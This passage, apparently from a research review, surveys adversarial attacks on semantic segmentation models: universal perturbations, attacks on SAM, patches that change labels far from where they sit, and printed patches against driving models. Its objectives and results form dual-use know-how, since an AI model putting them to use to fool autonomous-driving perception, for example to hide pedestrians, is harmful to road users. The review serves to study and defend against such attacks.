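The size of the generator matters more. The small generator was about 4% of the size of the attacked model. A generator twice the size of the attacked model removed 96.3% of the chosen pixels, and 95.4% when the attacked model had been trained on BDD100K, another set of street scenes. Chen and colleagues do not report what share of the other labels survived in these tests. They also tested whether their attacks transfer between two versions of DeepLabV3+, but reported a single score that combines changed and preserved pixels. An attack that did nothing could score well by preserving every other label, so the score is weak evidence of transfer.

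### Coarser noise

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *PB-UAP*, assume that the attacker has images, their true labels and the parameters of a model. The model can be the attacked one or a surrogate that stands in for it. With a limit of 10/255, the attack maximises the sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathcal L_{CE}^{w}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)}_{\text{wrong labels}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)}_{\text{different outputs}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{MSE}\big(\phi(x+\delta),\phi(x)\big)}_{\text{coarse noise}}.$$

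MSE is the mean squared difference, and $\phi$ is a wavelet filter that removes fine detail from an image.

The first two terms form the feature-separation module. One is a cross-entropy that weights correct and misclassified pixels differently, and the other pushes the model's final outputs away from those for the clean image. The paper contradicts itself about the weights. Its definition of the mask gives already misclassified pixels a weight of 0.7 and correct ones 0.3, the opposite of SegPGD's approach, but the names of the two loss terms suggest that the two weights are swapped.

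The last term is the low-frequency module. Song and colleagues argue that neighbouring pixels of an object look alike, and that a segmentation model uses this context to smooth out fine noise. They therefore try to make the coarse structure of the attacked image differ from that of the original.

The filter is linear, so $\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)=\phi(\delta)$, and the term doesn't depend on the photograph except where the attack clips colours to the valid range. The module therefore pushes the attack towards coarse noise, whatever the image. With the simplest wavelet, $\phi$ replaces each block of 2 by 2 pixels with its average. A block with noise of 10, −10, 10 and −10 contributes nothing because its average is zero, while a block with 10 in all four places contributes the most that noise of this size can.

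Song and colleagues used PB-UAP to attack PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab, testing each with two backbones (the part that extracts features), MobileNet and ResNet-50. The attack reduced mIoU to 9.7–18.8% on Pascal VOC and 3.2–8.7% on Cityscapes. On Pascal VOC, it beat the best of five other attacks by 15 to 31 points, depending on the model.

Song and colleagues tested the five attacks on the same models and data, but they do not say whether every attack had the same number of training steps. They also do not explain how they made SegPGD and TranSegPGD universal, since both originally fit noise to a single image. Fast Feature Fool, the forerunner of GD-UAP, lowered one DeepLab model's score only from 53.50% to 53.49% and left another's unchanged at 58.90%. Even random noise did more harm than that in the experiments of Mopuri and colleagues, so the attack may not have run properly on these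 models. The comparison leaves out both GD-UAP and the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues.

Results from the separate papers give only a rough idea of how these attacks rank. All the attacks in the table below are untargeted, have access to the attacked model and change each value by at most 10 levels:

| Attack | Images for building the pattern | True labels | Attacked model | Dataset | mIoU left (%) |
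|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP | None | No | FCN-8s | Pascal VOC | 42.8 |
| GD-UAP | 2,833 with less background | Only to select images | FCN-8s | Pascal VOC | 28.1 |
| PB-UAP | Yes | Yes | DeepLabv3+, ResNet-50 | Pascal VOC | 18.8 |
| PB-UAP | Yes | Yes | DeepLabv3+, ResNet-50 | Cityscapes | 4.4 |
| Generator | Yes | Optional | FCN-8s | Cityscapes | 4.0 |

The two GD-UAP rows are directly comparable and show how much images help that method. The two PB-UAP rows show how much the dataset matters, since the same attack on the same architecture leaves four times as much mIoU on Pascal VOC as on Cityscapes. The difference between GD-UAP's 28.1% and the generator's 4.0% therefore doesn't measure the effect of the better objective alone. On Cityscapes, PB-UAP has no clear lead over the much older generator, although PB-UAP attacks newer models.

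Song and colleagues report that patterns built on one model work very well on the others, which would let an attacker develop the attack on a surrogate model. However, every model in that test had a MobileNet backbone, so the result supports transfer only between models that extract features similarly. An attacker who doesn't know the target's backbone could do much worse.

### When the user chooses what to segment

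A user prompts SAM (Segment Anything Model) by clicking on an object or drawing a box around it, and SAM returns the object's outline as a mask, without assigning a class. Early attacks on SAM altered the mask for one particular prompt, so the user could sometimes avoid the attack by clicking elsewhere.

Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, avoid this problem by attacking the part of SAM that never receives the prompt. An image encoder $\phi$ first turns the picture into a list of numbers, the embedding. SAM computes this once and then combines it with each prompt to produce a mask. If the embedding is badly wrong, every mask based on it should suffer. For a universal pattern, they solve

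$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\phi(x_i+\delta)-\phi(x_i)\big\|_2^2.$$

The attacker needs the parameters of SAM's encoder and some images, but no labels, prompts or masks. Like GD-UAP, the attack disturbs features instead of labels, so the attacker cannot control what SAM returns.

Croce and Hein used 100 training images and drew a random batch of 10 at each step to keep the pattern from fitting particular images. They rescaled the images' gradients to the same length before adding them, so that no image could dominate the step, as one can when Metzen's method averages raw gradients. At 8/255, they ran 500 steps, or 5,000 gradient computations. Metzen's largest runs, which had to produce a chosen label map, used far more.

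Croce and Hein first tested SAM's automatic mode, which tries to segment every object in the picture. With a universal pattern of 8/255, SAM produced almost no masks for most new images, and sometimes produced many small masks that matched no object. A 4/255 pattern degraded the masks less, but still noticeably. They show these results as example images.

For a numerical test they took 589 masks from 100 ADE20K images and gave SAM one point inside each, as far as possible from the edge. They built the universal patterns on 100 other ADE20K images, with only 100 steps. The scores are the average IoU over masks, not over classes as in ordinary mIoU, and the clean score was 59.9%:

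| Largest change | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise fitted to each image (%) | 16.7 | 11.6 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| One pattern for all images (%) | 59.0 | 45.1 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

A universal pattern has almost no effect at 1/255, where image-specific noise already ruins most masks. At 8/255 it does about as much damage as image-specific noise at 2/255, so in this test the attacker needed roughly four times the change per pixel to make the pattern universal. The comparison uses the same masks and prompts for both attacks, but the image-specific attack had a better optimiser. Croce and Hein expect that more images or steps would strengthen the universal patterns.

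SAM's settings can also affect an attack. One option segments several crops of the picture separately and merges the masks. With this option, SAM recovered some objects, especially small ones, despite noise that Croce and Hein had optimised on whole images. When they optimised the noise on random crops as well, it did more damage under this setting and slightly less under the standard one. They tested this only with image-specific noise, so it is unclear how well crops would protect against a universal pattern.

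The patterns built for SAM hardly affected SEEM, another promptable model, which also labels the classes in a scene. At 8/255, SEEM's label maps stayed mostly stable, particularly with its larger encoder. Noise of 1/255 fitted to an image and to SEEM's own encoder was enough to change the predicted classes, so SEEM is not robust in general. Croce and Hein attribute the weak transfer to differences between the two encoders. It limits a use they propose for such patterns, protecting photographs shared online from automatic segmentation, because the person sharing a photograph usually can't know which model will process it.

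Later universal attacks on promptable models include *DarkSAM* (2024), which several members of the PB-UAP team co-wrote, and attacks on SAM2 and SAM3. Croce and Hein measured their success rates on the original SAM with its largest encoder, and the poor transfer to SEEM is a reason not to assume similar rates for SAM2 and SAM3.

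## How does a patch change labels outside the area it covers?

The universal patterns described so far cover the whole image. An adversarial patch leaves most of the image unchanged, but it can still change the labels of pixels outside the patch. For example, a patch on a wall can make a segmentation model relabel a car across the street.

A patch can change labels outside the area it covers because each pixel's label depends on the pixel's whole receptive field. An attacker can optimise a patch inside that field to push the pixel's logits towards another class, but a patch outside it can't affect them. Newer models have larger receptive fields because context improves accuracy, and *Delving into the Remote Adversarial Patch in Semantic Segmentation* identifies these larger fields as the source of a new kind of attack.

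### How distant pixels come to matter

In a plain FCN, each layer combines features only from neighbouring positions. After many layers the receptive field can be large, but distant pixels usually have little influence.

PSPNet adds pyramid pooling. It averages the features over the whole image and over smaller regions, and attaches these averages to the features at each position. With $N$ positions and features $h_j$, the average over the whole image is

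$$g=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N h_j.$$

A patch that covers 2.3% of the positions supplies 2.3% of the values in this average. Through the average it can affect every pixel, but it has to produce extreme features to change the average much.

PSANet and DANet connect every position to all the others with learned weights. DANet uses a form of self-attention, in which the new feature at position $i$ is

$$y_i=\sum_j M_{ij}v_j,\qquad M_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_l\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)}.$$

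The network computes the vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ from the features at each position, and $d$ is the number of entries in $k$. The attention weights for each position $i$ sum to one, but they depend on the image, so an attacker can design a patch that gets a larger share. Suppose the patch covers 23 of 1,000 positions. If all the scores $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$ are equal, the patch gets 2.3% of the weight. If the attacker raises the patch's scores by 5, each of its positions gets 148 times the weight of a position outside it, and the patch gets 78% of the total.

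### Changing the street to hide the cars

In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019, revised for the ECCV conference in 2020), Nakka and Salzmann tested how far this influence reaches. Their attacker wants to hide the people and vehicles in a street scene but is allowed to change only static parts, such as road, buildings and sky.

Let $M$ be 1 where the attacker may change the image and $F$ be 1 where the labels should change. In an indirect attack the two masks don't overlap. The attacker solves

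$$\min_\delta\ \sum_{j:F_j=1}\mathcal L\big(f(x+M\odot\delta)_j,\,t_j\big)+\sum_{j:F_j=0}\mathcal L\big(f(x+M\odot\delta)_j,\,\hat y_j\big).$$

The target $t_j$ is the nearest background label, as in Metzen's attack on pedestrians, and $\hat y_j$ is the model's original prediction. The second sum penalises changes to all other labels, including those of the perturbed pixels.

Nakka and Salzmann ran PGD for up to 100 iterations and stopped once 90% of the targeted pixels had their target label. They used 150 Cityscapes images, reduced to 1024 by 512 pixels, in which vehicles cover at least 8% of the image. When the attack could change all static pixels, with changes limited to about 2.5 levels out of 255, it relabelled 85% of the targeted pixels for PSPNet and PSANet but only 29% for the FCN. All three networks use a ResNet-50 backbone, so the context modules in PSPNet and PSANet are the most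 likely reason for the difference.

Static pixels next to a car lie within any network's receptive field. Nakka and Salzmann therefore also kept the perturbation at least $d$ pixels away from every moving object. The table gives the share of targeted pixels that received their target label:

| Network | Clean mIoU (%) | $d=0$ (%) | $d=50$ (%) | $d=100$ (%) | $d=150$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
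| FCN | 66 | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRN (dilated convolutions) | 64 | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| DANet | 67 | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSPNet | 73 | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 |
| PSANet | 72 | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 |
| U-Net | 34 | 89 | 70 | 60 | 47 |

At a distance of 100 pixels, the attack has no success against the FCN but still relabels about two thirds of the targeted pixels for PSANet. Success declines with distance partly because a larger $d$ leaves the attacker less area to perturb. For the FCN, the Euclidean length of the perturbation halves as $d$ grows from 50 to 150 pixels while its largest entry stays the same, which suggests that the usable area shrank to about a quarter. The networks can still be compared at the same distance.

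These perturbations were also clearly visible. The limit was about 128 levels, and in the runs with a minimum distance, the largest change averaged between 64 and 125 levels, depending on the network.

The table supports the claim that networks which use distant context are more sensitive to indirect attacks. Nakka and Salzmann conclude more broadly that more accurate networks are more sensitive, which the table does not support. DANet is only one point more accurate than the FCN but far easier to attack from a distance, and DRN is less accurate than the FCN but easier to attack. The clearest counterexample is U-Net, whose results appear only in the preprint's supplement. It is by far the least accurate network, but at 150 pixels it is as vulnerable as PSANet.

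### Choosing a few effective places

Changing all the static pixels isn't practical for someone who wants to put up a poster. Nakka and Salzmann therefore searched for the parts of the scene with the most influence. They divided the static area into blocks $M_1,\dots,M_T$ and added a penalty to the attack's objective $J$:

$$\min_\delta\ \lambda_2\sum_{t=1}^T\|M_t\odot\delta\|_2+\lambda_1\|\delta\|_2^2+J(\delta).$$

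The first term produces group sparsity, leaving most blocks with no perturbation, because it doesn't square the length of each block's perturbation. Shrinking one block's length from 0.1 to 0 reduces the term as much as shrinking another's from 1 to 0.9. With squared lengths, the reductions would be 0.01 and 0.19, so removing the last of a block's perturbation would do little to reduce the term.

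After this search, the attacker keeps the blocks with the largest perturbations and optimises again inside them without the sparsity penalty. On Cityscapes each block was 120 pixels wide and 60 high. When the attacker could use only 5% of the static area, the attack relabelled 44% of the targeted pixels for PSANet, 21% for PSPNet and DANet, 4.5% for DRN and 1% for the FCN. Five per cent of the static area is at most 4.6% of the image, or about three blocks.

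Nakka and Salzmann ran the same test on 250 Pascal VOC images, with the attacker changing the background to hide the objects. Changing 5% of the background relabelled 69% of the targeted pixels for PSANet and 12% for the FCN. For PSANet, the rate was 80% with 10% of the background and 68% with 25%. The smaller sets of blocks lie inside the larger ones, so a good optimiser should do at least as well with more area. The search had evidently not found the best perturbations.

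This experiment sets no minimum distance between a block and the objects it hides, so some of the chosen blocks may touch those objects. The distance test is therefore better evidence of long-range influence, but this experiment does show how little area an attacker needs. The perturbations are also digital and fitted to one image, which makes them much easier to use than the small sticker that Nakka and Salzmann have in mind.

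### One patch at the centre of every image

A patch that works in many scenes is closer to that sticker. Nakka and Salzmann optimised one on 100 Cityscapes validation images and tested it on the other 400. They fixed it at the centre of the image because learning its position as well made the optimisation unstable. The attack is untargeted and may change any label in the image, including those under the patch. The patch is added to the photograph and can change pixel values by at most 77 levels, so it is weaker than a patch that replaces the pixels.

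For Pascal VOC, Nakka and Salzmann used 100 images for training and 150 for testing. The table shows the share of all pixels whose predicted label changed, for patches of different sizes:

| Network and dataset | 1.0% of the area | 2.3% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, Cityscapes | 2 | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| DRN, Cityscapes | 3 | 8 | 14 | 28 |
| DANet, Cityscapes | 4 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 3 | 11 | 27 | 83 |
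| PSANet, Cityscapes | 37 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| FCN, Pascal VOC | 6 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| PSANet, Pascal VOC | 4 | 8 | 28 | 56 |

A patch covering 2.3% of the image does large damage only to PSANet on Cityscapes, although Nakka and Salzmann stress that this size is enough to attack both PSANet and PSPNet. The patch changes 11% of PSPNet's labels, and on Pascal VOC, PSANet barely differs from the plain FCN. The FCN is clearly more robust in all these comparisons only when the patch is larger.

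### Separating covered pixels from distant ones

The success rates for the centre patch count every changed label, including those of pixels under the patch. If a patch covers a share $s$ of the image and a share $c$ of all labels change, then at least

$$\frac{c-s}{1-s}$$

of the uncovered labels must have changed. For the 2.3% patch on Cityscapes, this gives at least 59% for PSANet, 9% for PSPNet and 2% for the FCN. At 9% of the area the bound for the FCN is 10%, so even there the damage extends beyond the patch, although Nakka and Salzmann describe it as limited to the attacked area.

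A fall in mIoU doesn't separate the two effects either. Suppose a patch covers the only bus in an image that contains all 19 Cityscapes classes. Even if no other label changes, the IoU for buses falls to zero, which can lower the image's mIoU by 5.3 points. It is also unclear whether losing the "bus" label counts as an error, because those pixels now show a poster instead of the bus behind it.

Leaving the covered pixels out of both the intersection and the union avoids this problem. An evaluator should also test a harmless picture of the same size in the same place, because any object that hides part of a scene removes context. The difference between the two scores on uncovered pixels then measures the effect of the optimised pattern itself.

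A patch can change the labels of uncovered pixels on the object that carries it. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation Problems* (2022), a patch attached to a blue cylinder makes the model label the cylinder as a cube. In most networks, a fairly small receptive field is enough for this. A score for each distance from the patch would distinguish such cases from label changes farther away, such as on the other side of a street.

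In indirect attacks, the masks for changed pixels and targeted labels don't overlap, so success on the targeted labels measures only the effect outside the changed area. Nakka and Salzmann report this success separately from the share of other labels that stay the same, which was above 98% in most experiments. Without the second score, readers couldn't distinguish an attack that relabelled the whole image as road from one that relabelled only the cars.

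### Placing a chosen class somewhere else

An attacker may also want to add something to the scene. Mirsky (2021), in *IPatch*, built patches that make a model see a chosen class at a chosen place, such as pavement in the middle of a road, while the patch sits elsewhere. The attacker solves

$$\min_P\ \mathbb E_{x,l,s}\ \mathcal L\big(f(A(x,P,l,s))\odot m,\ t\big),$$

where $A$ resizes the patch $P$ to scale $s$ and inserts it into image $x$ at location $l$. The mask $m$ keeps only the model's output for the chosen class in the target region, and $t$ is the output that the attacker wants there. For busy street scenes, Mirsky used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, as the loss.

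Training a patch at random positions and scales makes it more robust, but training often fails to converge if these vary widely from the start. Mirsky therefore begins with a small range of positions and widens it by one pixel whenever training converges or a time limit passes. In a test on 70,000 images from BDD100K, the patch could be placed anywhere in the image after an hour of training, and it soon performed better than a patch trained on the full range from the start.

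The main experiments used CamVid images of 480 by 360 pixels and 37 models, which combined five architectures with eight encoders (backbones). An attack succeeds if the model assigns the chosen class to at least 80% of the target region. Images that already have this class in the target region don't count. Because the patch doesn't cover that region, this criterion directly measures remote influence.

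Mirsky first fitted patches to single images. A patch had to be about 60 to 75 pixels wide to fool the model, and nearly all attacks succeeded at a width of 100 pixels, where the patch covers 5.8% of the image. Enlarging the target region about threefold during training made the attack more successful in the original 20-by-20 square. Mirsky's explanation is that a patch can extend a nearby region of pavement more easily than create an isolated one.

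A patch's effect also depends on the content of the scene. These patches can't create a distant object on a blank image, which suggests that they work by changing how the model interprets existing context. However, the same kind of patch did work on blank images against the object detector YOLOv3, and Mirsky has no explanation for the difference.

Patches trained on many images, scales and positions also worked on new images, but their success varied by class. Their success rate was about 98% for trees and 25% for buildings, while patches fitted to single images reached 50% for trees and 65% for buildings. Mirsky suggests that training on many images produces stronger attack methods but rules out very specific patterns. The single-image patches were trained for only three minutes and many were still improving, so the gain for trees may be partly due to the multi-image patches' longer training.

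Every model that Mirsky attacked directly was susceptible for at least one class. FPN and Unet++, which combine features from several scales, were the most susceptible architectures, and PSPNet was the least. Nakka and Salzmann found PSPNet more susceptible, but mainly in comparison with a plain FCN, which Mirsky didn't test. In their preprint, U-Net, the predecessor of Unet++, was also easier to attack than PSPNet at 150 pixels. The two sets of results are compatible if PSPNet is more susceptible than the plain FCN and less susceptible than the U-Net family.

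Mirsky reports an average success rate of up to 93% for the four easiest classes, but this figure may depend on colour values outside the range from 0 to 255. Patches work better when such values are allowed, and the abstract of the journal version, *IPatch* (2023), describes the segmentation analysis as "without pixel clipping". If the 93% depends on these values, no image file or printed poster could reproduce it.

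The patches are also easy to spot in the label map, because the loss covers only the target region. When Mirsky required all other labels to stay the same, the patch lost much of its effect on distant regions. Nakka and Salzmann preserved almost all other labels, but they fitted each perturbation to one image.

### Attention in transformers

Transformers apply self-attention repeatedly, so a patch can affect distant positions at many layers. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared models with different forms of attention. In a Vision Transformer (ViT) or the similar DeiT, every position can attend to the whole image. Swin restricts attention to local windows, which shift between layers.

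They first measured the effective receptive field, which describes how strongly each input pixel affects an output. They summed the outputs at the central pixel over the classes, computed the gradient of this sum with respect to the input, and averaged it over 1,000 images from ADE20K. The outputs must be logits, because probabilities always sum to one and the gradient of their sum would be zero. The field was small for the convolutional backbone ConvNeXt, medium-sized for Swin, and almost as large as the image for ViT.

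They then used DAG to optimise a patch of 150 by 150 pixels in the lower right corner. One target map, "permute", replaces each class in the scene with a class that isn't there. The other, "strip", consists of stripes of random classes. The score is the mIoU between the model's output and the target map, so a high score means that the attacker controls the output:

| Head and backbone | Attention | Permute (%) | Strip (%) |
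|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt | None | 6 | 5 |
| FCN, ResNet-101 | None | 7 | 7 |
| FPN, PoolFormer | None | 10 | 9 |
| UPerNet, Swin | Local | 21 | 17 |
| SeMask, Swin | Local | 29 | 26 |
| Nonlocal, ResNet-50 | Global | 40 | 39 |
| Segmenter, ViT | Global | 75 | 64 |
| UPerNet, DeiT | Global | 79 | 85 |

An attacker can place a patch in one corner and make the DeiT model output most of an arbitrary label map across the whole image. Attention seems to matter more than whether the network is a transformer. PoolFormer has a transformer's structure but uses pooling instead of attention, and the attack scores about as low on it as on the convolutional networks. The attack scores much higher on Nonlocal, which adds global attention to a convolutional backbone. The three UPerNet models have the same head, but the attack's score for the permuted map rises from 6% with no attention to 79%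 with global attention.

The backbones differ in other ways, including their training, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. A cleaner test would limit how much weight any one position can receive in an otherwise identical model. Yuan and colleagues propose such a limit as a defence.

Their score also measures how closely the predictions match the target classes, not how many labels are wrong. If a patch made the ConvNeXt model mislabel every pixel, but not with the target classes, the score would be close to zero. The low scores therefore don't prove that models without attention keep their correct labels. Nakka and Salzmann measured changed labels, and attention alone did not explain their results. The centre patch, which covered 2.3% of the area, changed 60% of labels for PSANet but only 10% for DANet, although both models use attention to connect all positions.

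Newer convolutional models can also mislabel pixels outside the patch. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows this in a Cityscapes example with PIDNet-L, a real-time model, but one example isn't enough to tell how often it happens.

The ranking by attention may also hold only for patches on segmentation models. Yuan and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which Swin's local attention was less robust than ViT's global attention when noise covered the whole image. They suggest that a classifier with global attention can still use other regions when noise has corrupted the most important one. A segmentation model, however, has to label every pixel, and global attention can spread the patch's effect to pixels whose own surroundings are intact.

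## Do printed patches work in real streets?

Nearly all the patches described so far were digital, with the pattern written into the image file. A printed patch appears in camera images at varying sizes and angles and under varying light, and neither the printer nor the lens reproduces the pattern exactly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) tested one kind of attack on Cityscapes images, then in a driving simulator, and then with a poster beside a real road.

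They tested three real-time models, ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, which are fast enough to label a car's camera images as they arrive. They also tested PSPNet, a slower model that pools features over the whole image, but only on Cityscapes.

### Training a patch for many views

Noise fitted to one photograph stops working when the angle or the light changes, which is the reason that *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* gives for studying patches instead. But a patch only survives such changes if the attacker trains it on them. Nesti and colleagues do this with EOT. They look for the patch $\delta$ that does the most damage on average over many images and many random changes:

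$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb E_{x,\zeta,\eta}\ \mathcal L\big(f(g(x,\zeta(\delta),\eta)),\,y\big).$$

Here $\zeta$ changes the patch's appearance, $\eta$ sets its position and size, and $g$ replaces that part of the photograph $x$ with the changed patch. The attacker optimises the patch with gradients summed over the training images. Unlike in EOT attacks on classifiers, the loss is computed over all the pixels, and the random placement also determines which pixels the patch covers.

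On Cityscapes, Nesti and colleagues randomly enlarged or shrank the patch by up to 20%, moved it from the centre of the image by up to half its own width and height, and added some random noise. They kept the movement small so that the optimisation would stay stable and converge faster. These changes don't include perspective, although a billboard beside a road usually appears at an angle.

The paper's *Supplementary material* (2022) describes two further terms in the loss. One favours colours that a printer can reproduce, and the other penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because printing and photographing a noisy pattern smooths it out. The supplement reports that the smoothness term was crucial in the real world, but the colour term was not strictly needed.

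### A loss for the pixels outside the patch

Cross-entropy has the same weakness here as in attacks on the whole image, because pixels that are already wrong dominate the gradient. It can also rise through new errors under the patch, when the attacker wants errors elsewhere. Nesti and colleagues leave the covered pixels out and split the rest into two groups. If $\mathcal L_C$ is the summed cross-entropy of the pixels that are still correct, and $\mathcal L_W$ that of the pixels that are already wrong, the patch moves in the direction

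$$\gamma\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal L_C}{\|\nabla\mathcal L_C\|_2}+(1-\gamma)\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal L_W}{\|\nabla\mathcal L_W\|_2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of uncovered pixels that are still correct. (The paper's text swaps the names of the two groups, but its formula and its stated aim agree with this version.)

Suppose 900 uncovered pixels are still classified correctly, each with a gradient of length 0.1, and 100 are misclassified, each with a gradient of length 1. If the gradients within each group point the same way, the misclassified pixels contribute 100 to a plain sum and the correct ones contribute 90. Dividing by the lengths removes this advantage, and the weights become 0.9 for the correct pixels and 0.1 for the misclassified ones.

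SegPGD also starts by focusing on correctly classified pixels, but it never gives misclassified pixels more than equal weight. Here, misclassified pixels get 70% of the weight once 70% of pixels are misclassified. This may suit a patch that has to work in many views, since a pixel that is barely misclassified in one view can easily be classified correctly in the next.

Nesti and colleagues compared the losses on ICNet, using a 200 by 400 pixel patch. With EOT, the new loss converged after about 25 passes through the training images, while cross-entropy was still improving slowly after 200 passes, or nearly six hours. Cross-entropy computed without the pixels under the patch was also slow, so excluding those pixels doesn't explain the gain by itself. Every fixed value of $\gamma$ they tried, from 0.5 to 1, also beat cross-entropy.

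### Patches on Cityscapes images

They trained each patch on 250 Cityscapes images and tested it on the 500 validation images. The three patch sizes cover 2.1%, 3.8% and 8.6% of the image. As controls they used a random pattern of the same size and a patch trained without EOT, always at the centre of the image. Each cell gives the mIoU (%) with the random pattern, the EOT patch and the fixed patch, in that order:

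| Model | No patch | 150 × 300 | 200 × 400 | 300 × 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78 | 70 / 58 / 54 | 67 / 50 / 45 | 60 / 38 / 28 |
| BiSeNet | 69 | 63 / 45 / 39 | 61 / 29 / 21 | 54 / 19 / 5 |
| DDRNet | 78 | 73 / 65 / 55 | 71 / 59 / 42 | 65 / 45 / 9 |
| PSPNet | 79 | 76 / 42 / 33 | 73 / 23 / 0 | 67 / 1 / 0 |

The smallest EOT patch lowers DDRNet's score by 8 points more than a random pattern does, and PSPNet's by 34 points more. The fixed patch always does more damage than the EOT patch, because it only has to work in one position.

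The largest random pattern lowers ICNet's score by 18 points, probably mostly because it hides objects. *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from the same group, scored only the pixels outside the patch. Under that scoring, a random pattern of the same size lowered ICNet's score by only 3 points. With the EOT patch, ICNet scored 43%, so the gap between the optimised and random patterns was 32 points, compared with 22 in the earlier paper. The gap also widened for BiSeNet, from 35 to 43 points, and for DDRNet, from 20 to 23. If the patches in the two papers were similarly strong, the earlier scores understated how much these patches affect the rest of the image.

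Rossolini and colleagues also split the patch in two, with the same total area, and placed one half-size patch around the centre of each half of the image. The cells give the mIoU (%) outside the patches, with random patterns and then with EOT patches:

| Model | One patch, 2.1% of the image | Two patches, same total | One patch, 8.6% of the image | Two patches, same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
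| ICNet | 76 / 62 | 74 / 49 | 75 / 43 | 68 / 21 |
| BiSeNet | 67 / 48 | 64 / 50 | 65 / 22 | 60 / 20 |
| DDRNet | 77 / 70 | 75 / 60 | 76 / 53 | 72 / 35 |

Two patches clearly work better than one against ICNet and DDRNet, as expected if each patch mainly affects its surroundings. BiSeNet is an exception. At the medium size (not shown here), one patch left it with 32% and two left it with 45%. Rossolini and colleagues say this suggests that the size of each patch matters more for this model than the number.

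These patches are designed to cause errors of any kind. Hiding pedestrians is harder, and Rossolini and colleagues tested it with pairs of patches. A pair fitted to a single image lowered the pedestrian class's IoU from 48–65%, depending on the model, to 19–30%. A pair designed to work on every image lowered it only from 76% to 73% on ICNet, from 85% to 70% on BiSeNet and from 89% to 88% on DDRNet. Metzen's universal noise, which covered the whole frame, hid most pedestrian pixels in new images.

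Some models were easier to attack than others when the goal was to make them label road as pavement. Using the same pair of patches on all images cut the IoU of the road class from 98% to 12% on DDRNet and to 37% on BiSeNet, but only to 94% on ICNet. Rossolini and colleagues count only the DDRNet result as a good universal attack.

### On a simulated billboard

Nesti and colleagues added three billboards to a town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and collected images from a simulated car near each one. They first had to retrain the three real-time models on CARLA images because these look different from photographs.

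Because the simulator records where the camera and the billboard are, an attacker doesn't need to guess how the patch will appear. In the scene-specific attack, Nesti and colleagues compute the correct view of the patch for every training image. A point $p_S$ on the billboard lands in the image at

$$p_{\text{image}}=K\,T_{W\to C}\,T_{S\to W}\,p_S.$$

The matrix $T_{S\to W}$ converts positions on the billboard into positions in the town, and $T_{W\to C}$ converts those into positions relative to the camera. The attacker then multiplies by $K$ and divides by the distance from the camera to get pixel positions in the image. If the lens has a focal length of $f$ pixels, a billboard $w$ metres wide that faces the camera from $d$ metres away is $fw/d$ pixels wide. With CARLA's default 90-degree view and an image 2,048 pixels wide, $f$ is 1,024. The patch in these experiments was 7.5 metres wide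 and 3.75 metres high, so from 20 metres it would be 384 by 192 pixels, or 3.5% of the image. From 40 metres it would cover 0.9%.

During training the attacker inserts the patch with this projection. For the test, Nesti and colleagues put the finished patch on the billboard inside the simulator, which then drew it like any other surface. The table gives the mIoU (%) on new images of each scene with a random pattern, the fixed patch, the EOT patch and the scene-specific patch:

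| Model | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 51 / 51 / 49 / 48 | 64 / 64 / 61 / 61 | 63 / 63 / 59 / 59 |
| BiSeNet | 44 / 42 / 36 / 31 | 60 / 60 / 58 / 58 | 47 / 46 / 46 / 45 |
| DDRNet | 51 / 50 / 46 / 46 | 62 / 62 / 52 / 49 | 65 / 65 / 58 / 59 |

Averaged over the nine cases, the fixed patch, which is the strongest on Cityscapes, lowers mIoU here by only 0.4 points relative to a random pattern. The EOT patch lowers it by 4.7 points and the scene-specific patch by 5.7. On Cityscapes, the smallest patches lower the scores of the same three models by an average of 19 points without EOT and 13 points with it.

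Part of this drop may come from the scoring. Some Cityscapes classes never appear in the simulated town, and their IoU is usually zero with or without a patch. If 7 of the 19 classes were missing, an attack that lowered the IoU of each of the other 12 by 10 points would lower mIoU by only 6.3 points. The CARLA scores also include the pixels on the billboard, and the models had been retrained, so the two sets of numbers are only roughly comparable.

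By mIoU, the scene-specific attack did more damage than EOT in four of the nine cases, tied in four and did less in one, although Nesti and colleagues write that it beats EOT in almost all cases. Most of its advantage comes from BiSeNet in scene 1 and DDRNet in scene 2. The follow-up gives stronger evidence for the scene-specific attack. With two billboards, each carrying a full-size patch, the scene-specific patches did more damage than the EOT patches in all nine cases, lowering mIoU by an average of 7.2 points relative to random patterns, against 1.0 for EOT. Two patches that work together may depend on their exact relative positions, which random placement doesn't reproduce.

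### A poster beside the road

For the outdoor test, Nesti and colleagues drove through their city with an action camera on the dashboard and collected 1,000 images. They trained an EOT patch on these images against ICNet and printed it as a poster 2 metres wide and 1 metre high. They chose ICNet because it worked well on their images without retraining. Nobody had labelled the images, so they trained the patch using ICNet's own predictions as labels and could not compute an mIoU.

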